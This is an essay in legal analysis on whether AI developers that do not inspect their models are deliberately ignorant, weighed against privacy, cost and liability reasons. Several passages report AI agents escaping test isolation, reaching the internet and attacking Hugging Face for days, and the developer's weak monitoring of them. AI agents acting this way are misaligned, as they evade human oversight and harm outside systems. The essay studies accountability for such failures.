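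The timeline has no entries between 19 June and the review, and nothing in it indicates that anyone at OpenAI suspected the breach during those weeks. Without suspicion there was no deliberate ignorance, and the review was an effort to find out. The closest comparison is CarCo's unlinked databases, where the facts are in the company's records but nobody has put them together. On Diamantis's account, whether OpenAI knew before the review would depend on how much it would have cost to find one breach among billions of runs and whether other developers would have found it. The reports do not settle either point.

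The company knew by 12 August, so the doctrine of deliberate ignorance does not apply to the 29 days that followed. Sarch's duty to tell others does not apply either, because it concerns colleagues whose ignorance lets the company commit a crime. Services Australia, which owned the portal, was outside OpenAI. Whether OpenAI should have told the agency sooner depends on rules about disclosing security breaches. The timeline does not explain the delay.

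Information also moved slowly on the Australian side. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. These delays could have happened without anyone hiding anything. But both organisations now know where their information was delayed, and if they leave those arrangements unchanged, they will be in the position of CarCo's director after the auditor's warning.

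## What an AI developer that does not inspect its model fails to know

OpenAI's own records held evidence of the Medicare breach for weeks before a review found it. A developer that never searched its records would still not know of such a breach. Its ignorance alone does not bring it under the equal-culpability thesis, because Sarch's definition requires that the developer suspect a particular fact and have a reasonable way to check it. A developer checks by inspection, which here means any deliberate look at what its model does.

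### What a developer can look at

A developer can store and read users' conversations. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 and has pleaded not guilty. Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026) reports that he had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In the two hours before the attack, he asked it about a handgun and a shotgun, how the country would react to a shooting there, and when the student union was busiest. Anyone who read those questions together would have been alarmed.

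Finding the relevant conversations in time is much harder. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes OpenAI as saying that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day. Suppose a developer handles 500 million conversations a day and a reviewer reads one a minute for eight hours. Reading them all would take more than a million reviewers, which no developer could reasonably provide. But a reviewer can read a conversation flagged by a screening program in a minute. A developer that keeps no logs gives up both options.

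The developer can also test the model for a suspected behaviour before release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that they typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Testing for one known worry takes little work, since staff can put the same question to the model a few hundred times and count the bad answers. A clean result proves less than a bad one, because three hundred good answers in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the model fails less than about once in a hundred tries. Users will also phrase the question in ways the testers did not think of.

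Some researchers want developers to put such results into a safety case, a practice borrowed from other dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer that has to write one will find it harder to leave a doubt untested, because readers can ask for the evidence behind each step. The benefit depends largely on which models the safety case covers. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it releases outside the company, but only "in some cases" those of models it uses internally, where the risk is that they evade human oversight.

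In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally on experimental models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Monitoring agents in a closed test is easier than reading conversations, because the agents are supposed to be cut off from the internet and software can flag any outside connection. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of its tests.

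After an incident, a developer can look for others like it. Searching billions of runs is laborious, but investigators know from the first case what to look for. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times and made only 27 of those cases public. If that is right, OpenAI knew about the other cases, and the complaint to make is that it did not disclose them.

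Inspection would not tell a developer why a large model gives the answers it does, because nobody has a reliable way to trace that. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, told a state court in September 2026 that OpenAI and its chief executive "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). A developer may be reckless to release something it understands so poorly, but it has not refused an available explanation. However, it can usually find out what answers the model gives by asking it questions.

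### Being sure that something is going wrong somewhere

Suppose that 100 of the 500 million daily conversations, or one in five million, involve a user who is planning violence. The developer can be practically certain that at least one such conversation takes place today, but it has almost no reason to suspect any given one.

The thesis that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge is hard to apply to a developer that does not inspect its model. The developer already knows that some conversation today is dangerous, so it cannot be deliberately ignorant of that. It does not know whether any particular conversation is dangerous, but a one-in-five-million chance is too small to count as the serious suspicion that the definition requires. Accusations of deliberate ignorance often combine certainty about the general fact with ignorance of the particular one.

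Simons uses the term "statistical knowledge" for knowing that an activity will hurt someone without knowing whom. For example, a firm that builds a skyscraper may be sure from accident figures that some worker will be hurt. In his view, this knowledge does not by itself make the firm as culpable as someone who knows that his next act will hurt a particular person.

Whether a developer can be statistically certain that its model will have dangerous conversations depends mostly on how many conversations the model has. A large developer whose model has 500 million conversations a day, one in five million of them dangerous, is virtually certain to have at least one dangerous conversation on any given day. A small rival whose model has 10,000 a day, one in 20,000 of them dangerous, has about a 39 per cent chance. If statistical certainty counted as knowledge, the large developer would be the knowing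 wrongdoer and the small one merely reckless, although each of the small one's conversations is 250 times as likely to be dangerous.

Scale still affects how much a precaution is worth, as it did for CarCo's director with his 200 certificates. A developer that refuses a screening program whose cost is spread over 500 million conversations a day may show a good deal of disregard. But its fault is running a large risk without a cheap safeguard, and a prosecutor who has to prove knowledge of a particular crime cannot do so by adding up small suspicions about many conversations.

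### Twitter v. Taamneh

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar gap in a civil case. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for aiding an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They said the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to stop it.

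According to the official summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that Twitter and other companies were liable for assisting an ISIS attack. The justices accepted that the family had alleged the companies knew they were playing "some sort of role" in ISIS's enterprise. But the companies had to have knowingly and substantially assisted the attack itself, and nobody claimed that ISIS had used the platforms to plan it. The companies had treated ISIS much like their other users. Their fault, if any, was a failure to act, and the family had identified no duty to remove such users. The justices worried that a looser rule would make any communications company liable for wrongs it merely knew its customers were committing.

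The family did not need a theory of wilful blindness, since they said the companies actually knew that terrorists used their services. The decision is awkward for anyone who hopes to use deliberate ignorance against a developer, because treating ignorance as knowledge puts the developer, at most, in the position it would be in if it had known the same fact. If knowing that terrorists use a service is not enough for liability, neither is refusing to find out.

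Two later decisions support the same conclusion. In 2025 the Court threw out Mexico's suit against American gun makers. According to the law firm Weil (2025), the Court reasoned that the makers surely knew illegal sales were taking place, but that this did not make them participants. Howe (2025), in *Justices reject Mexico’s suit against gun manufacturers*, quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's objection, in a separate opinion, that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law. In March 2026 the Court reversed a billion-dollar copyright verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were infringing. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*, a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. Even specific knowledge does not satisfy that rule. Sarch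 thinks culpable ignorance can never substitute for purpose, so on that view deliberate ignorance would not satisfy it either.

*Taamneh* leaves some room for liability. The justices said that a person can aid a wrong without knowing all its details, and that help can be so systematic that the helper is liable for everything the group does. They also relied on the fact that the platforms mostly passed on what other people had written. A chatbot, however, composes its answers, and Uthmeier emphasizes this difference. "If that bot were a person," he said of the Florida shooting, "they would be charged with a principal in first-degree murder" (Gold, 2026, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found online.

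His comparison weakens the analogy with a company that only delivers the mail, but it does not show that OpenAI knew about the conversation. American courts attribute to a company what its employees know, and a chatbot is not an employee. Unless somebody at OpenAI had seen the conversation, or had been told about it and declined to look, the company did not know about it, and its ignorance was not deliberate.

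### When a general suspicion becomes specific

Suppose a user tells a developer that its model recommended ten times the safe dose of a heart medicine. That report could be a joke or a misreading, but over the next month 40 more arrive about the same drug. The developer now has a specific suspicion that its model gets this dose wrong, and a tester could settle the question in an afternoon by asking the model 200 times. If the developer cancels the test because a bad result would mean withdrawing the model, it is in much the same position as Ed with his suitcase. If a statute made it an offence to knowingly give out dangerous medical advice, this would be a strong case for treating the developer's ignorance as knowledge.

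It matters how often the model goes wrong. If it gave the wrong dose in 180 of the 200 tests, the developer could be nearly certain that the next person to ask would get a dangerous answer. It would not know who that person was, but a man who leaves a bomb in a railway station does not know his victims' names either. If the model went wrong once in 10,000 tries, the developer would know about the fault but have almost no reason to suspect any single answer, as in the skyscraper case.

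A failed internal test tells a developer more than outside reports do. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose in 3 of its first 20 trials and a manager then stops the testing. The developer already knows that the model sometimes makes this mistake, and the manager has avoided learning only how often. He could hardly claim not to know about the danger, though he might truthfully say that he did not know whether the error rate was 2 per cent or 30 per cent.

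Even an accurate screening program can give a developer only weak grounds for suspecting any one conversation. If 100 of a day's 500 million conversations are dangerous, a program that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 will also flag about 50,000 harmless ones. A flagged conversation then has roughly one chance in 560 of being dangerous, far below the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires. But about 105 reviewers could read all the flagged conversations in an eight-hour day at a minute each, and once a reviewer finds what looks like a plan, the company suspects one identifiable person.

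According to Newsmax, seven lawsuits over the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, which killed eight people, allege that OpenAI's system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Safety staff, they say, urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders only closed the account, and she opened another and carried on. If this is true, the leaders had a specific suspicion and were not avoiding the logs, which their staff had already acted on. They did not know whether she meant it, and the police were better placed to find out. The suits accuse the company of failing to warn, which describes the alleged fault better than deliberate ignorance would. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not reporting the account, and the company says it would refer such an account to the police under its current rules.

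A warning from staff counts for more when it names something the company can check. WLRN reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". That warning may give executives good reason to reconsider their whole approach, but it gives them no particular fact to confirm or avoid learning.

California's case over Hugging Face falls between these examples. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. An employee who misses a sign is at most negligent, while one who sees it, suspects an escape and decides not to follow it up fits Sarch's definition, so a court would need to know who saw what. According to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit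 singles out one company for a problem that every leading laboratory has, but his objection does not bear on whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the signs.

### Which duties depend on knowledge

Many of the rules that bind developers do not require knowledge, so the equal-culpability thesis does not matter under them. A company can be liable for negligence if it should have known of a risk, and its failure to test can itself be the negligent act. California is suing OpenAI partly under its unfair business practices law, which generally requires no proof of knowledge or intent. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice among the requirements its framework is meant to meet. The EU's act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and assess their risks, so a provider that declines to do so breaches the act whatever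 it suspected. The act allows fines for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones.

Reporting duties can raise the same problem when they depend on what a company knows. California's act gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer that never investigates may never trigger the deadline. American law similarly requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they actually know of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. If a service refuses to open a file that its own system has flagged, the question is whether that refusal is as culpable as knowing what the file contains.

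Knowledge matters most when prosecutors accuse a company of helping someone else to commit a crime. French law defines an accomplice as a person who *knowingly* assists. In May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked investigating judges to place Elon Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three of his companies under formal investigation. The alleged offences include spreading sexual images made without consent and denying crimes against humanity with the help of Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. Newsday also reports alleged complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images, which would depend on what the people running the platform knew. If they say they did not know, the prosecutors may have to argue that they chose not to find out.

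Nobody seems to have tested that argument against an AI developer. By mid-November 2026 there was no reported ruling on whether a developer had been deliberately ignorant of what its model did, and no reported prosecution built on that theory. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, which began in April 2026, comes closest. Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026) notes that a person who aids or counsels a crime in Florida can be guilty as a principal. Gold quotes Uthmeier as promising to look at "who knew what, designed what or should have known what", and at whether individuals knew that "this type of dangerous behavior might take place". "Should have known" is the language of negligence, and almost anyone who works on a chatbot knows that some user might one day ask it for help with a murder. To prove deliberate ignorance, Uthmeier's prosecutors would have to find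 an employee who suspected something about Ikner's conversations and decided not to read them.

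## Privacy, cost and liability as reasons for not inspecting a model

An employee who decides not to read a suspicious conversation may have a good reason, and may say that the conversation was private or that checking would have cost too much. He may be less willing to admit that the company's lawyers were afraid of what he would find.

Suppose a developer runs a companion chatbot that lonely people talk to every day. Several users complain that after weeks of conversation it encouraged them to stop taking prescribed medicine. The developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the chatbot does this regularly. It expects to earn $10 million from the chatbot this year, and the chatbot will do $50 million of harm if the suspicion is right. The developer could read stored conversations, have its staff test the chatbot, or withdraw it. It does none of these things, and the suspicion is correct.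 Suppose also that a statute makes it an offence to knowingly offer a service that harms users in this way.

Under the unrestricted equal-culpability thesis, this developer is as culpable as one that knew, whatever its reason for not looking. The reason matters on the other accounts. Sarch asks how culpable the failure to inquire was, Husak and Callender ask whether the developer wanted to keep a defence, and Hellman asks whether it was justified in staying ignorant.

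### Privacy

People tell a companion chatbot things they would not tell their friends, and many would stop if they thought the company's staff were reading. The company's reason for not reading resembles a defence lawyer's reason for not questioning his client too closely, since both protect a relationship in which people need to speak freely. In a note to *The Point of Mens Rea*, Yaffe observes that strong social norms support respecting other people's privacy, so most of us often have a motive for not inquiring. He therefore expects the wilful ignorance doctrine to make many more people guilty as accomplices. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowing what one's confederates are doing is often enough for complicity.

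The lawyer has a duty to keep representing his client, whereas the developer can withdraw the chatbot. Respect for privacy gives the developer a reason not to read the conversations, but not to keep offering a product that may be hurting people.

Yaffe's model can put limits on the excuse. Reading the conversations would spare users an expected $20 million of harm (0.4 × $50 million) and cost the developer an expected $4 million in earnings (0.4 × $10 million). If reading did users no harm, declining to read would make sense only to a developer that gave their interests at most 0.2 (4/20) of the weight it gave its own. The limit is the same for a developer that knew. If the intrusion itself did users $4 million of harm, their net benefit from reading would fall to $16 million, and the limit would rise to 0.25 (4/16).

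With an intrusion of $12 million, the limit reaches 0.5. It goes no higher, however much users value their privacy, because the developer still chooses to do an expected $20 million of harm for $10 million. A serious concern for privacy can therefore reduce the developer's culpability only to that of a reckless developer that had no way to check.

The chatbot may be hurting the same users whose privacy is at stake, so the developer can ask them what they want. Those who complained would probably let staff read their conversations. Reading them might not settle how often the chatbot gives the bad advice, but it would show whether the complaints were true.

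### A law that does not require providers to look

American law already allows some companies not to look for evidence of terrible harm. An online service's duty to report child sexual abuse material begins only when it has "actual knowledge", as the judge explained in *United States v. DiTomasso*, a case involving the chat service Omegle. Section 2258A(f) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, headed "Protection of Privacy", adds that the duty does not require a service to monitor any user or the content of any communication.

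The same statute punishes a provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report. The maximum fine for a first failure was $150,000 in the 2022 U.S. Code. By January 2026, the Code set it at $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users. Higher fines give a service more reason to avoid finding anything. According to ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Determines That ISP Compliance with NCMEC Reporting Requirements Does Not*, the Fourth Circuit remarked under an earlier version of the law that the fines might encourage providers to avoid discovering material they would have to report.

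A developer could argue from section 2258A(f) that legislators value users' privacy above inspection, but the section also helps prosecutors by leaving searches voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not those a company makes for its own purposes, so defendants sometimes argue that a provider was searching for the government. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the judges rejected a defendant's argument that two federal statutes had turned the providers' searches of his accounts into government action. In the Fourth Circuit's case, it mattered that the law did not require the provider, AOL, to search. If Congress made these searches compulsory, prosecutors would find it harder to defend them.

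Section 2258A(f) limits only the reporting duty and does not forbid providers to look, so a provider cannot claim an obligation not to inquire. It also does not clearly cover a service that has already flagged a particular file, since opening one file is hardly the same as monitoring users. Opening the file takes a moment, although it may turn out to be an innocent family photograph. Under Sarch's restricted thesis, a service that leaves it unopened to avoid the duty to report would probably be treated as if it knew. The companion chatbot's developer has received specific complaints, so it is closer to the service with the flagged file than to one that has never looked.

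### Analysis without reading

The privacy excuse is weaker if software can describe what happens in conversations without showing them to anyone. *Clio* (2024) presents such a tool, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to study how people use them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from this kind of analysis, describes how Clio works:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
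2. A program groups similar descriptions into clusters, and each cluster receives a summary.
3. The program removes clusters that contain few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
4. A second use of a language model grades each summary from 1, for one with direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for one with only general details.

The companion chatbot's developer would need descriptions of the chatbot's advice as well as of what users asked. The design allows this in principle, since the model can write several descriptions of one conversation.

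Such a tool may not answer the developer's question if the fault is rare. If the chatbot gives the bad advice in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of a million conversations will contain about 100 examples, enough to pass a threshold of 50 if the program groups them together. If it does so in one conversation in 100,000, the sample will contain only about ten, which the program will remove, and the developer would need at least five million conversations. The same threshold would remove a single user who was planning a shooting. A tool like Clio therefore makes privacy a poor excuse for ignoring a common fault, but it weakens that excuse much less when the suspicion concerns a rare fault or one person.

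The tool leaves some privacy risks. *Clio* acknowledges that identifying details could survive if the safeguards fail together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without naming anyone in it. These risks are more serious when a company publishes the summaries than when a few of its staff use them to investigate a complaint.

A developer also has a reason not to keep conversations. National Law Review's *Every Prompt Leaves a Record* reports that in 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The order stood even though OpenAI would have to keep billions of conversations. A company that stores conversations for inspection therefore cannot promise users that nobody else will obtain them. But it could analyze the conversations, keep the summaries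 and delete the originals.

### Cost and delay

In Yaffe's model, the limit rises with the cost of a check, and the increase equals that cost divided by the expected harm. For the companion chatbot, the expected harm is $20 million, so the limit is 0.2 if the check is free and rises by 0.05 for every $1 million it costs.

| Cost of the check | Highest weight on others' interests that skipping it allows |
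|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2, the same as for a developer that knew |
| $0.5 million | 0.225 |
| $2 million | 0.3 |
| $6 million or more | 0.5, the same as for a developer that could not check |

A developer that skips the $0.5 million check shows almost as little regard for others as one that knew, and its breach of the duty to inquire is probably serious enough for Sarch's restricted thesis. Skipping a $6 million check adds nothing to the developer's fault in offering the chatbot uninspected. The developer would gain nothing by running that check and selling only a safe product, since the expected return of 0.6 × $10 million equals the cost of the check.

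The price of a thorough audit does not excuse a developer for running no test, so before accepting a figure like $6 million, a court should ask whether a cheaper check would have been useful. Suppose the audit costs $6 million, while a $0.5 million test would detect the fault only half the time. Skipping the cheaper test allows a weight of up to 0.2 + 0.5/(0.5 × 20), or 0.25, which is still close to knowledge.

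The loss of the chatbot's earnings is not a cost of checking, because a developer that already knew of the fault would also give up $10 million if it decided to stop. An executive who calls a test too expensive because it might end a profitable product has the same motive as a developer that knows of the fault and continues anyway. The possibility of a false alarm is a more legitimate cost. If the test wrongly failed a safe chatbot one time in ten, it would put $0.6 million of expected earnings at risk (0.6 × 0.1 × $10 million) and raise the limit by 0.03. The developer could reduce that risk by repeating the test whenever the chatbot failed it.

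Delay also costs money, though often less than executives suppose. Two weeks without the chatbot would cost this developer about $385,000, which raises the limit only to about 0.22. The delay would cost far more if a competitor took the developer's customers. On Hellman's account, a delay is a better reason for not checking if it deprives users of something they need, as with the drug manufacturer's patients, than if it only postpones revenue.

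Speed was reportedly the reason in a recent case at OpenAI. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describe emails in which two employees told top executives, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security protocols.

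If this account is right, Husak and Callender would not count the executives as deliberately ignorant, because they wanted to meet a release date, not to preserve a defence. Sarch's definition probably does not cover them either, because a warning that monitoring is weak need not make anyone suspect that a particular group of agents has escaped. It is like the auditor's warning to CarCo about its missing link between departments. If the executives put off the same concern before every release, their conduct would come closer to the repeated failures that Sarch discusses in *Iterated Reckless Ignorance as a Substitute for Knowledge*.

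### Fear of liability

Lawyers may advise a developer not to test its chatbot because claimants could use a bad result against the company. There seems to be no published account from 2025 or 2026 of an AI company stopping an inquiry into one of its models on legal advice. The lack of accounts is only weak evidence that this does not happen, because companies can usually keep such advice confidential.

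The nearest documented case concerns social media. In 2023 the District of Columbia sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers, and then tried to take them back. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams refused to let it. Her ruling, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, describes them:

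- Two documents record advice to remove parts of the research that showed Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were, because government investigators could use them.
- A third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- A fourth concerns a planned presentation to executives about the harmful content that teenagers saw.

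Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice in order to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

Other judges have been more sympathetic to Meta. In January 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company had not tried to destroy evidence, and let it keep certain communications confidential if it produced complete versions of the documents (Yuan, 2026, *Meta didn’t engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). A Los Angeles judge reached a similar result that week. In June a federal magistrate judge again refused to make Meta hand over lawyers' communications, but ordered it to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck (Daily Journal, 2026,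 *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). In July, however, Washington, D.C.'s highest court declined to set aside the orders against Meta (Varona, 2026, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*).

The judges were deciding what Meta could keep confidential, not whether it was deliberately ignorant. Only some of the alleged advice would have kept anyone ignorant. Removing a finding from a report hides what the company already knows. Shortening a presentation to executives could keep them from learning what the researchers know, the kind of wrong that Sarch's duty to inform others covers. Blocking a study before it starts is closest to Ed's refusal to open the suitcase.

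Lawyers also give plenty of innocent advice about research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice (2026), defending Meta's position on behalf of business in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, point out that lawyers routinely correct imprecise language, such as a draft that presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. They fear that companies will stop asking for advice if they can't count on it staying confidential. They also quote the Los Angeles ruling, under which advice about the direction of future research is confidential unless someone destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The ruling still allows the company's opponents to comment on the change in its research direction.

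A useful way to assign blame is to ask whether the company can still learn the truth after following its lawyer's advice. It can if the lawyer changes "our chatbot is making people ill" to "eleven users told us they had stopped taking their medicine", but not if he cancels a test of the chatbot.

A developer can argue that the law penalises companies for testing their models, which is a better reason not to test than the mere wish to escape blame. If it tests its chatbot, finds a fault and repairs it, people who used the chatbot before the repair can use the results to sue. A competitor that ran no tests will have no results to hand over. The landlord in Allenbach and Zeckhauser who does not test for lead has the same incentive. The developer's fear is realistic. According to the National Law Review, a federal court in California held in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) that one side's AI test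 results were relevant to the other side's defences, although the results did not support the case of the side that produced them.

The argument is less persuasive when much of the liability is for injuries the chatbot caused. Suppose a bad result would cost the developer $15 million in claims, for an expected cost of $6 million (0.4 × $15 million). If we counted all of that as a cost of checking, the developer would seem no worse than a merely reckless one. But suppose $13 million of the claims would compensate people the chatbot had injured, and the other $2 million would come from misunderstood documents and pressure to settle weak claims. The developer owes the $13 million, so it should get no credit for trying to avoid paying it. Counting only the $2 million gives an expected cost of $0.8 million and a limit of 0.24, which is still close to knowledge.

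The developer's fear of damaging test results also does not explain why it keeps the chatbot running, since it could avoid creating such results by withdrawing the chatbot without testing it. Ignorance would not protect the developer in a negligence case either, because the complaints in its files and its failure to follow them up would be evidence against it.

The liability argument is more useful to a legislature deciding how to treat honest testers. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to repairs the defendant made after an accident, because people might otherwise be afraid to make them. A similar rule could protect the results of tests that a developer ran promptly after a complaint, if the developer acted on them. Such a rule would make it harder to excuse a developer that refused to test.

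Some developers inspect their models despite the legal risk. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. This is limited evidence, because Hugging Face had already told OpenAI about the attack, so the company could no longer remain ignorant of it. OpenAI's wider review of its agents' actions in recent months is better evidence, because the company looked for incidents that nobody had reported and notified the organisations affected.

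### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Companies rarely admit that they avoided a test for fear of a lawsuit, and an executive may sincerely believe he is protecting privacy when the deciding reason was money. As with the pain doctor, jurors can judge which reason was decisive partly from what the developer did on other occasions.

If a developer profits from having its engineers read conversations to find out what keeps people talking, it cannot easily claim that privacy prevented them from reading conversations about medicine. The Seventh Circuit compared Tantchev's containers with his trucking business in the same way. The developer may still have an innocent explanation. Its users may have agreed to one use of their conversations and not the other, or it may have measured only how long they talked, without anyone reading what they said. The same reasoning applies to cost. A company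 that spends $3 million on a study of how to keep subscribers will struggle to explain why $0.5 million was too much for a safety test.

It also helps to ask whether the developer would still have refused to inspect the model if nobody could use the findings in court. Legal protection would not make reading private conversations less intrusive or a test cheaper, so a developer sincerely concerned about privacy or cost would still have refused. If the developer would have agreed, its real reason was liability.

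Nobody can observe that imagined situation, but jurors can look for something close to it. Suppose the developer's lawyers offered to commission the test and keep their analysis confidential. If the developer still declined, saying that staff would have had to read intimate conversations, that reason is more believable. Such confidentiality can harm the public, however, because companies can claim too much of it. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master*, reports that in October 2026 Meta agreed to an independent review of potentially thousands of documents it had withheld, after a federal judge criticised its privilege claims.

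A developer can pass this test and still be insincere, because legal protection would not change its mind if it feared that a bad result would force it to withdraw a profitable chatbot. Jurors should therefore also ask whether it tried anything less intrusive or less expensive. The companion chatbot's developer could have asked the people who complained for permission to read their conversations, had staff talk to the chatbot for several weeks, or used a tool like Clio. A developer that rejected one intrusive method but tried the others was probably worried about intrusion, but privacy does not explain why a developer would try none of them.

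Developers can also admit outside inspectors while limiting what they see and publish. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems but withheld some information, such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Trade secrets are therefore a much stronger reason to restrict what inspectors may publish than to keep them out.

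The timing of a decision can also be evidence of its motive. A rule that deletes every conversation after 30 days is good evidence of concern for privacy if the developer adopted it before anyone complained. It is much weaker evidence if the developer adopted it a week after the first complaints about the medicine. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*, OpenAI told a court that xAI had directed its employees to use messaging tools that delete messages automatically, although xAI was planning to sue and had a duty to preserve them. This is a litigant's allegation, not a finding, and it concerns staff messages rather than model records.

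A developer suspected of avoiding a test can point to times when it acted on bad results at its own expense. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Under Luban's test, which depends on what a person would have done with the facts, a record like this suggests that the developer would have withdrawn a dangerous chatbot if it had tested it. But Luban's test is as unreliable here as it was for Sarch's Jeff, because a manager who knows that his company always acts on bad results has more reason to prevent testing of the product on which his bonus depends.

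### How the reasons compare

Fear of liability is the worst of the three reasons for not inspecting a model. Husak and Callender require this motive for deliberate ignorance, the law gives it little weight as an excuse on Sarch's account, and Hellman could hardly call the resulting ignorance justified. Cost can be a good excuse or almost none, depending on how expensive the cheapest useful check would have been. Privacy is the best reason when the developer could settle the question only by reading many intimate conversations, but a poor one when the developer ignored other ways of finding out.

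The accounts disagree most about a developer that sincerely cites privacy or a small saving but could easily have inspected its model. Husak and Callender would not treat its ignorance as deliberate, while Sarch and Hellman probably would. A lesser offence of failing to take reasonable steps to inspect would fit this case well, as long as the legislature did not require a self-protective motive.

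The table assumes the developer's stated reason is its real one. In the first four columns of answers, "yes" means the developer's ignorance counts as knowledge. Where the answer is "no", the developer may still be reckless for offering the chatbot at all.

| Reason for not inspecting | Unrestricted thesis | Restricted thesis (Sarch) | Motive-sensitive account (Husak and Callender) | Justification account (Hellman) | Lesser offence of failing to inspect |
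|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, where only reading many conversations would settle the question | Yes | No, if the intrusion would be serious | No | No | Probably not guilty |
| Privacy, where less intrusive checks were available | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Guilty |
| Cost of $0.5 million | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Guilty |
| Cost of $6 million or more, with no useful cheaper check | Yes | No | No | Arguable, since the check is not worth its price but the developer could withdraw the chatbot | Probably not guilty |
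| Fear that claimants would use the findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Guilty |
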